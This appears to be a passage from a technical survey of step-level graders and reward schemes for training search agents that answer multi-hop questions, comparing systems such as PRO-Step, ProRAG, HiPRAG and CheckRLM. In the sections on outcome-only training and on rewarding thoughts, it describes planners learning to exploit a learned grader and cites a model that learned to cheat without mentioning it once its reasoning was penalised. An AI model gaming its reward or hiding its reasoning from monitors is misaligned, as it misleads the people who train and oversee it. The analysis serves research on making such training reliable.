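### Comparison with a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (building B, architect, the architect's name). Following triples from the question to the answer gives a path, and a developer can generate right and wrong paths without labelling any steps. Wang, Song and colleagues, in *DPRM*, treat a path from the question to the reference answer as true. They make false versions by changing an entity, changing a relation or breaking the link between neighbouring triples. The grader learns to prefer the true path p in each pair for a question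 Q, using the score

r(p) = γ · log( π(p | Q) / π_ref(p | Q) )

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model and γ sets the strength of the preference. Training minimises −log σ(r(true) − r(false)), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The log probability of a path is a sum over its steps, so the score splits into one term for each step, and these terms can serve as step scores. (The formula printed for a step also adds the term of the step before, which does not follow from the paper's own definition.)

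Another grader learns the same way from written reasoning, where the false versions contain wrong, missing or irrelevant steps. Wang and colleagues also convert each grader's training pairs into the other's format. To answer a question, the system alternates between graph and text for up to four rounds. The graph grader picks the best of eight candidate triples, the model writes reasoning steps from it, and the text grader picks the best of those steps.

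On Complex WebQuestions, the system's answers included the right one for 73.0% of questions, compared with 62.6% for the best rival. F1, which also penalises extra wrong answers, rose only from 59.4 to 59.9, so some of the gain may come from offering more answers. On an easier set, both measures rose by a point or less. When the graders were not trained on each other's data, the 73.0% fell to 68.2%.

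These labels measure whether a step fits the graph, so a true fact that is missing from the graph gets no support. A path can also count as true when its facts are the wrong ones for the question. In the invented example, building B, its engineer, the shared town and the river form a path of true triples that ends in the right answer, so under the rule above it would enter the training data labelled as true.

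### Mathematical graders on factual questions

Graders built for mathematics generalise poorly, even to harder mathematics. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that they usually fail on problems harder than those in two standard sets, and do worse than language models simply prompted to criticise each step.

In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) tested a published mathematics grader and VersaPRM, a published multi-domain grader, on factual questions. They sampled up to 128 chains per question and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more chains, the selected answers got worse, often falling below those of a majority vote. Kim and colleagues attributed this to the graders checking whether a chain is coherent but not whether its sources support it, so that sampling more chains gives the graders more plausible fabrications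 to choose from. They were promoting their own grader, which had trained on questions from one of the three test sets, but its advantage doesn't explain why the other two graders selected worse answers as the number of chains grew.

The DPRM study found little difference between published process graders and outcome graders on multi-hop questions. On Complex WebQuestions, the process graders had hit rates of 55.4% to 57.2%, and the outcome graders had hit rates of 55.3% to 57.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that these questions have too few steps for step grading to help.

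Some fields now have their own step graders. *BioPRM* (2026) grades the steps of biological protocols, and *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) presents a grader for the lines of a doctor's note. In one sample note, that grader gave an invented treatment a 0.7% chance of being acceptable.

### PRO-Step

PRO-Step combines a judge's labels, a grader that gives written explanations, and a tree search. Kim and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, which could search Wikipedia, attempt 2,000 multi-hop questions 16 times each, producing 31,728 complete chains with 109,664 steps. A larger model, QwQ-32B, read each chain and marked every step as good or bad with a written reason. It kept labelling steps after the first error, because a model with a search tool can recover by trying another query. Labelling the steps by sampling 16 completions from each would have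 required about 1.75 million extra chains, so using a judge that labels a whole chain in one reading can take less compute.

Under the rubric, the judge must ignore its own knowledge and treat any claim missing from the retrieved documents as a hallucination. It labels steps "bad" by default, including true steps that add no information. A good step must be supported by the documents and help answer the question. The judge sees the reference answer, so the labels are not entirely independent of the outcome. It marked 64% of the steps as good.

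Kim and colleagues checked 50 chains by hand and agreed with 84% of the judge's labels. Claude Opus 4.7 applied the same rubric to 500 steps and agreed with 81% (kappa 0.61). Agreement was high on final answers (kappa 0.82), moderate on search queries (0.52) and barely above chance on pure reasoning steps (0.12), which made up only 0.5% of the training data. Both audits test the judge's labels but not how well the grader reproduces them.

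The grader is an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to write the reason first and then the label. Unlike the judge, it never sees the reference answer. Kim and colleagues used it to build training data for the planner from 5,000 questions:

1. From each partial chain, the planner proposes up to three next steps, and the search engine adds documents to any query.
2. A finished chain earns the F1 of its answer, multiplied by 0.9 for each level of depth. The grader periodically scores unfinished steps as 1 or 0, with the same discount.
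3. The search adds each score to the totals of the earlier steps on that path, then explores branches that have scored well or had few visits.
4. After 64 rounds, it compares steps that share a parent. The value of a step is V = Q + 0.3r, where Q is the average score of its branch and r is the grader's verdict on the step itself.

When two such steps differ in value, the better one becomes the preferred step of a training pair. With a weight of 0.3, the grader's score can decide between steps with similar outcomes but not override large differences in outcome. It probably wouldn't reverse the preference in the river example, where the values are 0.88 and 0.19. Kim and colleagues also kept only pairs in which the preferred step led to a clearly better final answer, which left 15,877 pairs. Outcomes therefore still matter a lot, which may limit the damage if a planner learns to exploit the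 grader's mistakes, a risk that *VeriGate* (2026) describes.

The planner then learns from the pairs by direct preference optimisation. It uses the same loss as the DPRM graders, but here the loss makes the planner more likely to take the preferred step than the rejected one.

| System | Exactly right answers, average of five sets | Right answers with a flawed earlier step |
|---|---|---|
| PRO-Step | 34.5% | 26.8% |
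| PRO-Step without the grader | 32.7% | 40.3% |
| Search-R1 (outcome reward) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| StepSearch (process reward) | 33.2% | 33.0% |
| ReasonRAG (process reward) | 32.6% | 21.6% |

The grader added 1.8 points of accuracy, but this may overstate its effect. When the grader's weight was 0.5 instead of 0.3, accuracy was 31.4%, lower than with no grader, and with a weight of 1 it was 33.4%. This uneven pattern looks like noise between training runs, which the significance tests do not cover. Kim and colleagues also report the results for different weights on the same five test sets as the main result. Most of PRO-Step's lead over Search-R1 comes from one set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it was 9.2 points. On the other four, the two systems did not differ significantly, though PRO-Step used 5,000 training questions and Search-R1 about 170,000.

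The drop in flawed steps from 40.3% to 26.8% is larger and more relevant to drift. But QwQ-32B judged the flaws using the same rubric that was used to train the grader, so part of the drop may only reflect the planner learning to produce steps that QwQ-32B rates well. ReasonRAG had a lower rate than PRO-Step, but the difference was not significant.

In one extension, Kim and colleagues gave the grader's written reasons to the base model, had it redo its failed chains, and added the results to the training data. The planner fitted the new data better, but its accuracy fell to 23.8%. The redone chains often mentioned the feedback, which the planner does not receive when it is used.

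### Selecting a path for numerical claims

A grader can also reduce drift without training the planner, by choosing among several complete attempts. Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025), in *Think Right, Not More*, applied this to fact-checking claims that contain numbers. One claim said Kenyans abroad sent home over 400 billion shillings in 2021. One source confirmed the figure, and another gave a roughly equal amount in dollars. The model mistook the two amounts for a disagreement and labelled the evidence conflicting.

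Chungkham and colleagues use "reasoning drift" for cases like this, where a model leaves an accurate line of reasoning because it misreads the evidence. They found it in about 34% of 100 sampled claims. To address it, they sample ten reasoning paths and have a 3-billion-parameter verifier pick one. They call it a process verifier, but each training label applies to a whole path and depends only on whether the path's verdict matched that of professional fact-checkers. With just three possible verdicts (true, false and conflicting), bad reasoning will often reach the right one by luck, which trains the verifier to score it highly.

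Even so, it chose better than a majority vote. The scores below are F1 averaged over the three verdicts:

| How the system chose | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One path | 44.8 | 47.3 |
| Majority of ten | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| Verifier's pick of ten | 53.2 | 49.2 |
| Verifier's pick, for complex claims only | 53.9 | 51.0 |
| Perfect pick of ten | 72.9 | 66.0 |

Using one path for claims that looked simple made the system 1.8 times as fast and slightly more accurate. But with GPT-4o-mini, using the verifier to choose among ten paths lowered F1 on true claims from 40.7 to 26.3, while raising it on the other two verdicts. Chungkham and colleagues did not count drift again after selection, so their only evidence that it fell is better verdicts and a few worked examples. The gap between the verifier's results and those of perfect selection shows that the model often produced a correct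 verdict that the verifier did not select.

### When most flags are false alarms

How far to trust a grader depends on how common false steps are. Suppose 5% of steps are false, and a grader flags 90% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. Of 1,000 steps, 50 are false and the grader flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 true steps. Only 45 of its 140 flags are right, or about 32%. In general, if b is the share of false steps, c the share of those that the grader catches and f the share of true steps that it flags, then

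share of flags that are right = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

The same grader can look far better in a test where errors are common. The research agents in the previous section made errors in 2.9% of the spans in which they searched and 60.5% of those in which they chose between candidates. At those rates, about 21% of this grader's flags on searches would be right, compared with about 93% of its flags on choices. A developer should therefore test a grader on the mix of steps it will grade in use, and could set a stricter threshold for flagging searches than choices.

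The grader is wasteful as a filter. If its errors are independent, a ten-step chain with no false steps has only a 35% chance of passing without a flag (0.9¹⁰). Filtering raises the share of fully true chains from 60% to 94% but keeps only 22% of all chains. That may be acceptable for training data, where discarding a chain wastes only computing time, but a planner using the filter as it runs would keep abandoning sound work.

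Ranking avoids much of the problem, because the grader only has to score the better step higher, but it cannot help if every version of the step is false. Given one true and one false version, the grader passes the true one and flags the false one 81% of the time, reverses them 1% of the time, and ties them otherwise. With ties broken by a coin toss, it picks the true step 90% of the time. With nine false versions and one true one, this falls to 59%, because each false version is another chance for the grader to make a mistake.

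The grader is most useful as a trigger for a closer check, such as reopening the source. The system then checks the 140 flagged steps instead of all 1,000. If the closer check is reliable, it clears the 95 true steps and catches the 45 false ones. Once the planner has repaired those 45, the share of false steps falls from 5% to 0.5%. The five false steps that the grader missed could still enter the evidence store.

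## Training the planner on its steps

A step grader can flag a bad step or pick the better of two, but the planner will keep making the same mistakes unless training changes it. PRO-Step trained its planner on a fixed set of preferred and rejected steps. Most of the systems below instead use reinforcement learning, in which the planner keeps writing new chains and learns from their scores.

### What a reward on the answer can teach

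In one common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the planner writes several chains for the same question. Each chain earns a reward r, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the text of a chain more likely if its advantage, A, is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose six of eight chains reach the right river. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right chain has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Every step the planner wrote in a chain gets that chain's advantage, so training reinforces a guess in a right chain and discourages sound searches in a wrong one.

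More data solves part of this problem. Sound searches appear in right chains more often than in wrong ones, so the undeserved penalties average out over many groups. Outcome training can therefore still work, though slowly. But more data doesn't correct a bad step that rarely harms the answer. If the planner usually recalls birthplaces correctly, guessing them earns as much reward as looking them up, however many chains it writes.

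The model also learns nothing from a group when all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, because every advantage is then zero. *ARBOR* (2026) reports that such groups are fairly common when training search agents. *HaPRL* (2026), which studies agents that search images, adds that a right-or-wrong reward cannot rank correct chains against each other. Outcome-only training left its smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, with an average score of 34.0, which was 6.1 points lower than before training. Training that also scored correct chains on how well they searched gave an average of 44.3.

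### ProRAG's four stages

*ProRAG* (Wang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) trains Qwen3-8B to answer multi-hop questions by searching Wikipedia, and assigns each step its own advantage.

The planner first learns a fixed format. The MuSiQue dataset supplies sub-questions and documents for each question, and GPT-4o writes the reasoning that connects them. Tags mark each step, query, passage and intermediate answer so that the later stages can separate one step from the next. The planner trains on about 109,000 examples, each consisting of a partial chain and its next step.

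In the second stage, Wang and colleagues build the step grader. For each of 728 questions, a tree search runs 200 simulations of how the chain might continue and values each step by how often it leads to the right answer. These values have the same weakness as labels from repeated completion, so the researchers use the tree only to generate pairs of alternative next steps for the same chain. GPT-4o picks the more logical step in each pair, and human checkers agreed with 48 of 50 picks. The researchers then train the grader on 8,255 such pairs to score the chosen step higher than the rejected one. Because GPT-4o was judging logic, it isn't clear how well the grader detects an invented fact in a well-argued step.

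In the third stage, the planner writes several chains for each question. A step enters a new training set if its chain ended in the right answer and the grader scored the step above a threshold. The planner then trains on this set of about 105,000 examples, which gives reinforcement learning a better starting point.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on 10,000 further questions, with eight chains for each. The grader no longer changes. For every step, the training update uses a total of two advantages:

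A(step) = A(outcome) + β · A(process), with β = 0.3

The outcome advantage compares the F1 of a chain's final answer with the F1 scores of the other chains in the group. The process advantage compares the grader's score for a step with the grader's scores for the group's other steps. Both rewards include a bonus for following the format.

### A right answer with one bad step

Take chain A from the earlier comparison, which reached the right river but recalled the architect's birthplace without looking it up. Suppose that four of the eight chains in its group were right, so its outcome advantage is (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1. Suppose also that the grader's scores across the group have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Leaving out the format bonuses, the update looks like this:

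| Step | Grader's score | Process advantage | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds the architect | 1.2 | +1.0 | 1 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 1.30 |
| 2. Recalls the birthplace | −1.2 | −2.0 | 1 − 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.40 |
| 3. Finds the river | 0.8 | +0.5 | 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.15 |
| 4. Checks the river | 0.8 | +0.5 | 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.15 |

With an outcome reward alone, all four steps would have an advantage of 1. With both rewards, the bad step's advantage is still positive, so training makes that step more likely, but only about a third as strongly as its neighbours. The planner can learn to look up birthplaces anyway, because chains that do so and reach the right answer are reinforced more strongly at that step.

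The grader's step reward matters less on harder questions. If a share q of the group's answers are right, each right chain has an outcome advantage of √((1 − q)/q). With six right answers out of eight, that is 0.58, and the total for the bad step falls just below zero. With eight out of eight, the outcome advantage is zero, leaving only the grader's −0.6. With one out of eight, the outcome advantage is 2.65 and the bad step's total is 2.05, so a chain that gets a hard question right by luck has even its bad steps reinforced.

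### ProRAG's results

The table gives F1 on five benchmarks, with outcome-trained Search-R1 on the same Qwen3-8B model for comparison.

| Benchmark | Format training | Then outcome reward | Then outcome and step rewards | Full ProRAG | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 32.7 | 34.8 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 50.1 |
| HotpotQA | 38.8 | 44.8 | 49.7 | 52.8 | 54.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 33.3 | 43.1 | 48.6 | 51.1 | 45.2 |
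| MuSiQue | 32.5 | 32.4 | 32.8 | 34.1 | 29.5 |
| Bamboogle | 46.8 | 49.9 | 52.2 | 56.4 | 54.1 |
| Average | 36.8 | 41.0 | 47.0 | 49.2 | 46.7 |

(ProRAG prints an average of 42.6 for the second column of scores, which doesn't match the five results beside it.)

The full system scores 2.5 points higher than Search-R1. The fairest test of step rewards is to compare the two middle columns, which start from the same format-trained planner and differ by 6 points. More than half of that gain comes from PopQA, where ProRAG answers nearly every question after a single search and so has only one step to credit. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the five benchmarks, the gain is 0.4 points. Most of the improvement therefore can't come from showing the planner which part of a long chain was at fault, which is the usual explanation for why step rewards help. The planner may have learned something simpler from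 the grader, such as how to use the passage it had just found. It also already led Search-R1 on MuSiQue before any step rewards, after format training on MuSiQue's own questions.

When Wang and colleagues varied β, the weight on the step reward, average F1 was 46.7 at zero, 49.2 at 0.3 and 46.8 at 0.9. They think a heavier weight makes the planner fit the grader's mistakes. The run at zero presumably still included the filtering stage. If so, filtering without step rewards (46.7) does about as well as step rewards without filtering (47.0). The filter also required correct answers, and no run filtered on correct answers alone, so it's hard to say what the grader contributed to the filtering. With filtering but no reinforcement learning, F1 was 42.3.

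All of these numbers measure final answers. The PRO-Step study also counted correct answers whose reasoning included a flawed step. ProRAG has no such count, so its better answers don't establish that its chains drift less.

### Other ways to score a search

ProRAG's grader scores the reasoning in a step, while other systems score the search itself. *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAG-Gym, a framework in which GPT-4o ranks several possible next actions. It ranks answering above searching once the evidence is sufficient, precise queries above vague ones, and new queries above repeated ones. The planner then learns from pairs of better and worse actions. Training on only 1,000 questions raised the best agent's average F1 by 3.9 points. That agent drafts an answer, finds the first claim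 its documents don't support and searches for that claim next, so in chain A it would have looked up the birthplace.

Xiong and colleagues also compared graders trained on different labels. On 2WikiMultihopQA, F1 was 57.9 with a grader trained on GPT-4o's rankings, 55.6 with one trained only on outcomes, and 49.6 with one trained on labels from repeated completion. They attribute the last score to chains that reach the right answer from memory after a useless search. *SmartSearch* (2026) also rewards good queries, and criticizes most step rewards for being based on the reasoning instead.

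StepSearch needs no judge, because its training questions come with the documents that answer them. Each search earns

reward = gain − repetition

The gain is the average improvement, across the needed documents, in the closest match found so far. Repetition is the share of results that an earlier search had already returned. Suppose a question needs two documents and the closest matches so far score 0.8 and 0.1. The next search returns three passages. Two are repeats, and the third raises the second match to 0.7. The gain is (0 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.3 and the repetition is 0.67, so the reward, gain minus repetition, is −0.37, even though this search found the missing evidence. Searching for a known page again to check a claim would get a reward of −1, so training on this reward gives the planner little incentive to recheck claims.

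*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) penalises needless searches and missing ones. To find needless searches, it gives the model each search query again without any documents. If the model's answer matches what it concluded from the search, the search counts as needless. In steps without a search, a second model checks the claim, and a false claim counts as a missing search. A chain with a right answer in the correct format receives a reward of 1 + 0.4 × (share of steps with neither fault), so one bad step in four gives 1.3 instead of 1.4. This ranks the chains that reach the right answer, but the reward applies to the whole chain and does not identify the faulty step.

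HiPRAG would count the recalled birthplace in chain A as a good step because it was true, and would have counted looking it up as needless. This scoring is sensible if searches use a lot of resources and the aim is a correct answer. It conflicts with using an evidence store, which needs a source for the birthplace whether or not the planner remembers it.

The results for Qwen2.5-3B show the same conflict:

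| Penalty during training | Right answers | Faulty steps among those without a search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 47.5% |
| Needless searches only | 58.8% | 52.7% |
| Missing searches only | 63.3% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 38.1% |

Wu and colleagues recommend using both penalties because that gives the most correct answers. For someone worried about drift, the third row is better, because it has fewer than half as many faulty steps per step taken without a search, though its accuracy is 0.8 points lower. GPT-5 mini identified the faults in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from the planner learning to avoid steps that GPT-5 mini flags, rather than making fewer faults.

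*Evaluate-as-Action* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EvalAct, a system that requires the planner to rate the results of every search from 0 to 10. A low rating triggers a fixed instruction to ignore the results and rephrase the query, while a high rating triggers one to rely on them. In training, the ratings also adjust the outcome advantage, so that the probability of highly rated segments changes more than that of poorly rated ones. The planner gains nothing by giving every search a 10, because only differences within a chain count. The adjustment can't reverse the sign of the advantage, so a poorly rated search in a chain that reaches the right answer still becomes more likely.

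### Rewarding the plan

*D²Plan* (Luo, Wu and Feng, 2026) has the planner write a list of sub-questions before it searches, and a second model filters the search results. The planner earns one reward if the number of sub-questions matches the number of facts the question needs, and another for filling in later sub-questions as answers arrive or revising the plan after repeated failed searches. Removing either reward lowered accuracy by just under 2 points on average across three benchmarks.

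Counting a plan's parts takes little compute, but it doesn't detect plans with the wrong questions. For example, the plan "Who engineered building B? Where was he born? Which river runs through that town?" would earn full marks because it has the right number of parts. The reward for revision has a similar flaw, because any chain with a right answer receives it in full, even if it revised nothing.

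*DeepPlanner* (2025) strengthens the training update on the words of the plan that the model is least certain about, without scoring the plan itself. Its limitations section suggests rewarding plans for quality, feasibility and consistency as a separate direction.

### Against outcome-only training

Four of these systems have a comparison in which the same model trains with and without the step signal:

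| System | Model | Training questions | Outcome only | With step signal | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRAG, without filtering | Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 41.0 | 47.0 | 6.0 |
| StepSearch | Qwen2.5-7B | 19,000 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 4.0 |
| HiPRAG | Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | 61.2 | 67.2 | 6.0 |
| EvalAct | Qwen2.5-3B | 27,000 | 39.8 | 41.0 | 1.2 |

Each study averages its scores over its own benchmarks, and only the gains can be compared at all. ProRAG reports F1, while StepSearch and EvalAct report exact matches. HiPRAG's scores are high partly because it counts any answer that contains the reference answer as correct.

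The gains vary a lot with the set-up. StepSearch gained nearly 12 points with a 3-billion-parameter model. HiPRAG gained between 4.8 and 11.2 points across six pairings of model and training method. However, its largest gain was over a 7-billion-parameter baseline that had scored lower than the 3-billion-parameter one, so that baseline may have trained badly. In another HiPRAG run, with the weight of the step bonus halved, the gain was only 0.3 points.

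EvalAct's row shows a small gain because most of its improvement came from having the planner rate each search, before those ratings were used in the update. Trained on outcomes alone, the same model scored 33.5 without the rating step and 39.8 with it. That accounts for 6.3 of the 7.5 points gained, and using the ratings in the update added the other 1.2. The 1.2 is doubtful because Shu and colleagues report both 41.0 and 40.1 for the full system with the same settings, though the two averages may cover different questions.

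RAG-Gym and D²Plan have no row in the table because they compare whole systems. RAG-Gym's final agent, for instance, has a grader choose among ten candidate actions at every step, which Search-R1 does not. With that advantage, it generalized better than outcome-trained agents to benchmarks that neither had trained on. The outcome-trained agents also found fewer of the documents they needed, which suggests they answered from memory more often.

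### The case for rewarding only the answer

Outcome training needs a question, a reference answer and a way to compare the two. Step rewards add a judge, a list of needed documents or a second model to train, and each of these introduces errors. DeepSeek gave up on step graders for three reasons while training R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step. It is also hard to decide whether a step is correct, because models label steps poorly and people can't label enough of them. Finally, a planner trained against a learned grader ends up exploiting it, and retraining the grader to keep up takes more computing and complicates the process. DeepSeek still saw a use for graders in ranking finished answers. Its model learned to reason well from rewards for right answers and correct format.

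The best evidence for this side in 2026 comes from papers that argue for step rewards. A paper's own system usually wins its comparison, so the order of its rivals is more informative. When Wang and colleagues compared earlier methods on Qwen3-8B, outcome-trained Search-R1 reached an average F1 of 46.7, while HiPRAG and ReasonRAG, which both use step-level signals, reached 42.3. *Process vs. Outcome Reward* (2025), which introduced ReasonRAG, had reported better results than Search-R1 from 5,000 training examples against 90,000. Luo and colleagues tested published 7-billion-parameter agents and had a language model judge the answers. The outcome-trained R1-Searcher and ReSearch got 42.4% and 41.5% right, ahead of StepSearch at 40.3%. (Search-R1 trailed at 37.1%, so outcome training is no guarantee either.)

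EvalAct also supports this side. If a planner gains more from an extra assessment step than from finer-grained rewards, a developer might do better to redesign the chain and keep rewarding the answer.

The objection about exploitation is the hardest to answer. Suppose good steps in the grader's training data usually include a quotation, so the grader scores quotations highly. During training, the planner will eventually add a pointless quotation and get a better score. Because training reinforces whatever scores well, every step will soon have one, even if nobody intended it. The grader hasn't learned to penalize these quotations because it was trained on chains written before the planner began adding them.

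RAG-Gym shows signs of it. A grader picked the best of several candidate actions on medical exam questions, and accuracy fell from 72.8% with 15 candidates to 71.2% with 20. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the larger pool contained flawed actions that the grader overrated. The drop amounts to about 20 questions out of 1,273 and could be chance, but in the PRO-Step study other graders also chose worse answers as the number of chains grew. ProRAG's fall in accuracy at high values of β is consistent with it too, though its planner made only one pass through 10,000 questions against a fixed grader, which left little time to learn to exploit the grader's errors.

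### Replies

DeepSeek's first two objections are weaker for search than for reasoning in general, because a query and its results form a natural step and a judge can compare a claim with the passage it came from. The labels still have errors, as the previous section showed.

The usual way to limit exploitation of the grader is to make step rewards depend on the final answer. HiPRAG and HaPRL give no credit for good steps unless the final answer is right, so a planner gains nothing from well-graded steps that lead to a wrong one. It can still get extra reward for an unsupported step that the grader scores well, provided the answer is right. Where the needed documents are known, as in StepSearch, fixed rules can replace the learned grader. Rules have loopholes too, but a developer can read the rules to look for them.

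*OASES* (2026) ties the step reward more closely to the answer. After each search, it measures how well the model can answer the original question and rewards the search by the improvement. Over a whole chain, these rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score. If the model's score goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.9, the two searches earn 0.3 and 0.4, for a total of 0.7. A planner can't increase that total by adding searches that don't help. But the measure has the same weakness as repeated completion.

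A step reward derived from the answer is hard to exploit, but it can't detect a false step that happens to help. An independent judge of evidence can catch such steps, though it gives the planner something new to exploit. For reducing drift, the judge seems the better risk, provided the outcome reward stays dominant and someone regularly checks high-scoring steps by hand. A developer who only wants more right answers has much less reason to use step rewards.

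The matched comparisons all use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, on questions that usually need a few searches. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) notes that three earlier systems with step rewards, including SmartSearch, were never tested on tasks that take dozens of searches and page visits. In theory, knowing which step went wrong should help most on those tasks.

### Rewarding thoughts

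A step can include a query, the documents it returned, a claim with its source and the planner's free-form thoughts. StepSearch's search reward depends only on the documents, and RAG-Gym ranks queries and answers. ProRAG's grader also reads the reasoning, as does HiPRAG's check on steps without a search.

Many developers read a model's thoughts to find out what it is doing. Rewarding thoughts that look good could teach the model to write them regardless of what it does. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers warned against putting strong training pressure on the thoughts of frontier models, after a model penalised for thinking about cheating learned to cheat without mentioning it.

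A search agent's planner can avoid much of this problem by stating each claim in a separate field, next to a quotation and its source. The verifier needs this field anyway, and training can score it and the queries without scoring the thoughts.

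## Checking and revising while the chain runs

Even a well-trained planner will sometimes name the engineer instead of the architect, and the system then has to notice and recover before it answers. A feedback loop does this while the chain runs. Anyone who builds one has to make five choices:

| Choice | Options on the river question |
|---|---|
| When to check | After step 1, or once the model has named a river |
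| What to check against | The page about building B, a second source, or the model's own memory |
| What to send back | "Wrong", or "the page credits him with the structure, so look for the designer" |
| How much to rewrite | The name, everything that depends on it, or the whole chain |
| When to stop | When a source names the architect, or after a fixed number of failed attempts |

### Early and late checks

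Suppose the model names the engineer at step 1 but gets the step right on a second attempt, and that the checker makes no mistakes. The timing of the check then makes this difference:

| Check | Steps run | Claims checked | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 4 | 4 | Right river |
| At the end, last claim only | 3 | 1 | Wrong river |
| At the end, every claim | 6 | 6 | Right river |

Checking only the last claim misses the error, because a good source supports that claim. Checking every claim at the end catches the error, but the system then has to rerun steps 2 and 3. Early checks save work only when there is an error, since a chain without errors takes three checks either way. The one advantage of late checks is that evidence found at step 3 may expose a mistake at step 1 that was undetectable at the time.

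Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured what happens to errors that aren't caught early. They ran four agents in sequence on questions about company filings. The first agent extracted figures, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a report, and the fourth reviewed the report for consistency. Each agent saw only the previous agent's output. After the first stage, the researchers altered 346 figures across 140 questions, most of them by 15 to 40%. In their example, a company's cost of goods sold changes from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The second agent calculates a yearly rise from the false figure, and the third attributes the rise to supply problems.

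GPT-4o, working without the filings, flagged 72.0% of the altered figures after the first stage but only 50.9% after the last. Singh and Pawar then ran the pipeline again with checks in different places:

| | No check | One check at the end | A check after each of the first three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
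| Consistency score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Checks between the stages cut the survival of altered figures by 42 points compared with a check at the end, and the first check caught 75.4% of them. Consistency fell because the next agent removed the false figure without replacing it with the correct one in 87 of 266 cases.

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. Their comparison can't establish this, because the check at the end could flag a false figure but not correct it. It was therefore bound to do about as well as no check. The 42 points measure the value of correcting errors as well as of correcting them early.

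Singh and Pawar also model the pipeline as a Markov process, in which the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current one. An error starts as a raw figure, becomes part of a calculation, then part of a narrative, and finally becomes invisible. The three checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors, so the model predicts that 10.6% (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893) will survive all three. The measured survival was 16.2%, and they attribute the difference to rounding and changes of format.

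A bigger problem is that the formula should use each check's miss rate among the errors that escaped the earlier checks, but the reported rates are shares of all 346 errors. The three checks together caught 76.9%, only 1.5 points more than the first alone, so the second and third caught about 6% of what the first had missed. The other 23.1% escaped all three checks, but fewer survived to the end because some false figures drop out of a report unaided, as about 39% did with no checks. All three checks used the same number-matching rule, which probably missed the same figures each time. A second check of a different kind might have caught more.

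The study used small or older models (GPT-4o-mini in the first experiment and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the second) and planted numerical errors. Its checks compared each figure with known reference values, which is why only one of the 266 interventions targeted a correct figure. A research agent has no such reference values, so its checks will miss more errors and raise more false alarms.

### CheckRLM: correcting the text as the model writes it

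Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckRLM*, provide a fairer test of timing, because their system can correct errors both during the reasoning and after it. It interrupts a reasoning model after each paragraph:

1. A second model reads the paragraph and lists the factual claims that bear on the question.
2. A search engine looks up each claim, and the original question, and returns three documents for each.
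3. The second model compares the paragraph with the documents. If it finds a factual error, it changes as few words as possible.
4. The reasoning model continues from the corrected paragraph, as if it had written the correction itself.

The system makes at most ten such checks per question.

Checking during the reasoning gave better answers than checking afterwards with every combination of models that Xu and colleagues tried. One of their cases shows why. Asked when the director of the film *Slap Her... She's French* was born, the model first named David Zucker as the director. A check after the first paragraph changed this to Melanie Mayron. The model then gave a false birth date for Mayron, and the next check corrected that too. When the check came at the end, it also corrected the name, but the answer was still wrong. A late check bases its searches on the claims in the finished chain,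 and these were about the wrong person, so it retrieved no document with Mayron's date of birth.

With QwQ-32B as the reasoning model, CheckRLM averaged 45.4 over five question sets (the mean of F1 and exact match). Search-o1, which lets the model search as it reasons, averaged 41.5, and the model on its own averaged 21.8. But the checker in that comparison, Llama-3.3-70B, was twice the size of the model it was checking. With smaller checkers of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, CheckRLM averaged 37.8, 40.5 and 39.8, all below Search-o1. Training the 14-billion-parameter checker on about 5,300 pairs of better and worse outputs brought CheckRLM roughly level with Search-o1 on the three sets where Xu and colleagues tested it.

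Two design choices affect how well CheckRLM would work with an evidence store. When the documents contain nothing relevant to a claim, the checker has to leave the paragraph unchanged, so unsupported claims stay in the reasoning along with confirmed ones. Xu and colleagues also tried adding a summary of the retrieved documents to the reasoning, but this made results worse. When the search had found nothing, the summary often included that fact, and the reasoning model tended to conclude that the problem had no solution and give up.

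This seems to count against sending "unknown" back to the planner, as the loop in the opening section does, but CheckRLM's reasoning model had no use for the message because it could not search. A planner with a search tool can run another query.

### ReflectFact: did the answer come from the page?

Retrieving a page does not guarantee that the model used it. A model that already believes the engineer designed building B may glance at a page that mentions him and repeat what it believed. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectFact*, look for this by asking the question twice:

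1. The model answers the question with the evidence in front of it.
2. It answers the same question again without the evidence.
3. If the two answers differ, the first one stands.
4. If they match, the model answers once more and has to quote the passage that supports its answer.

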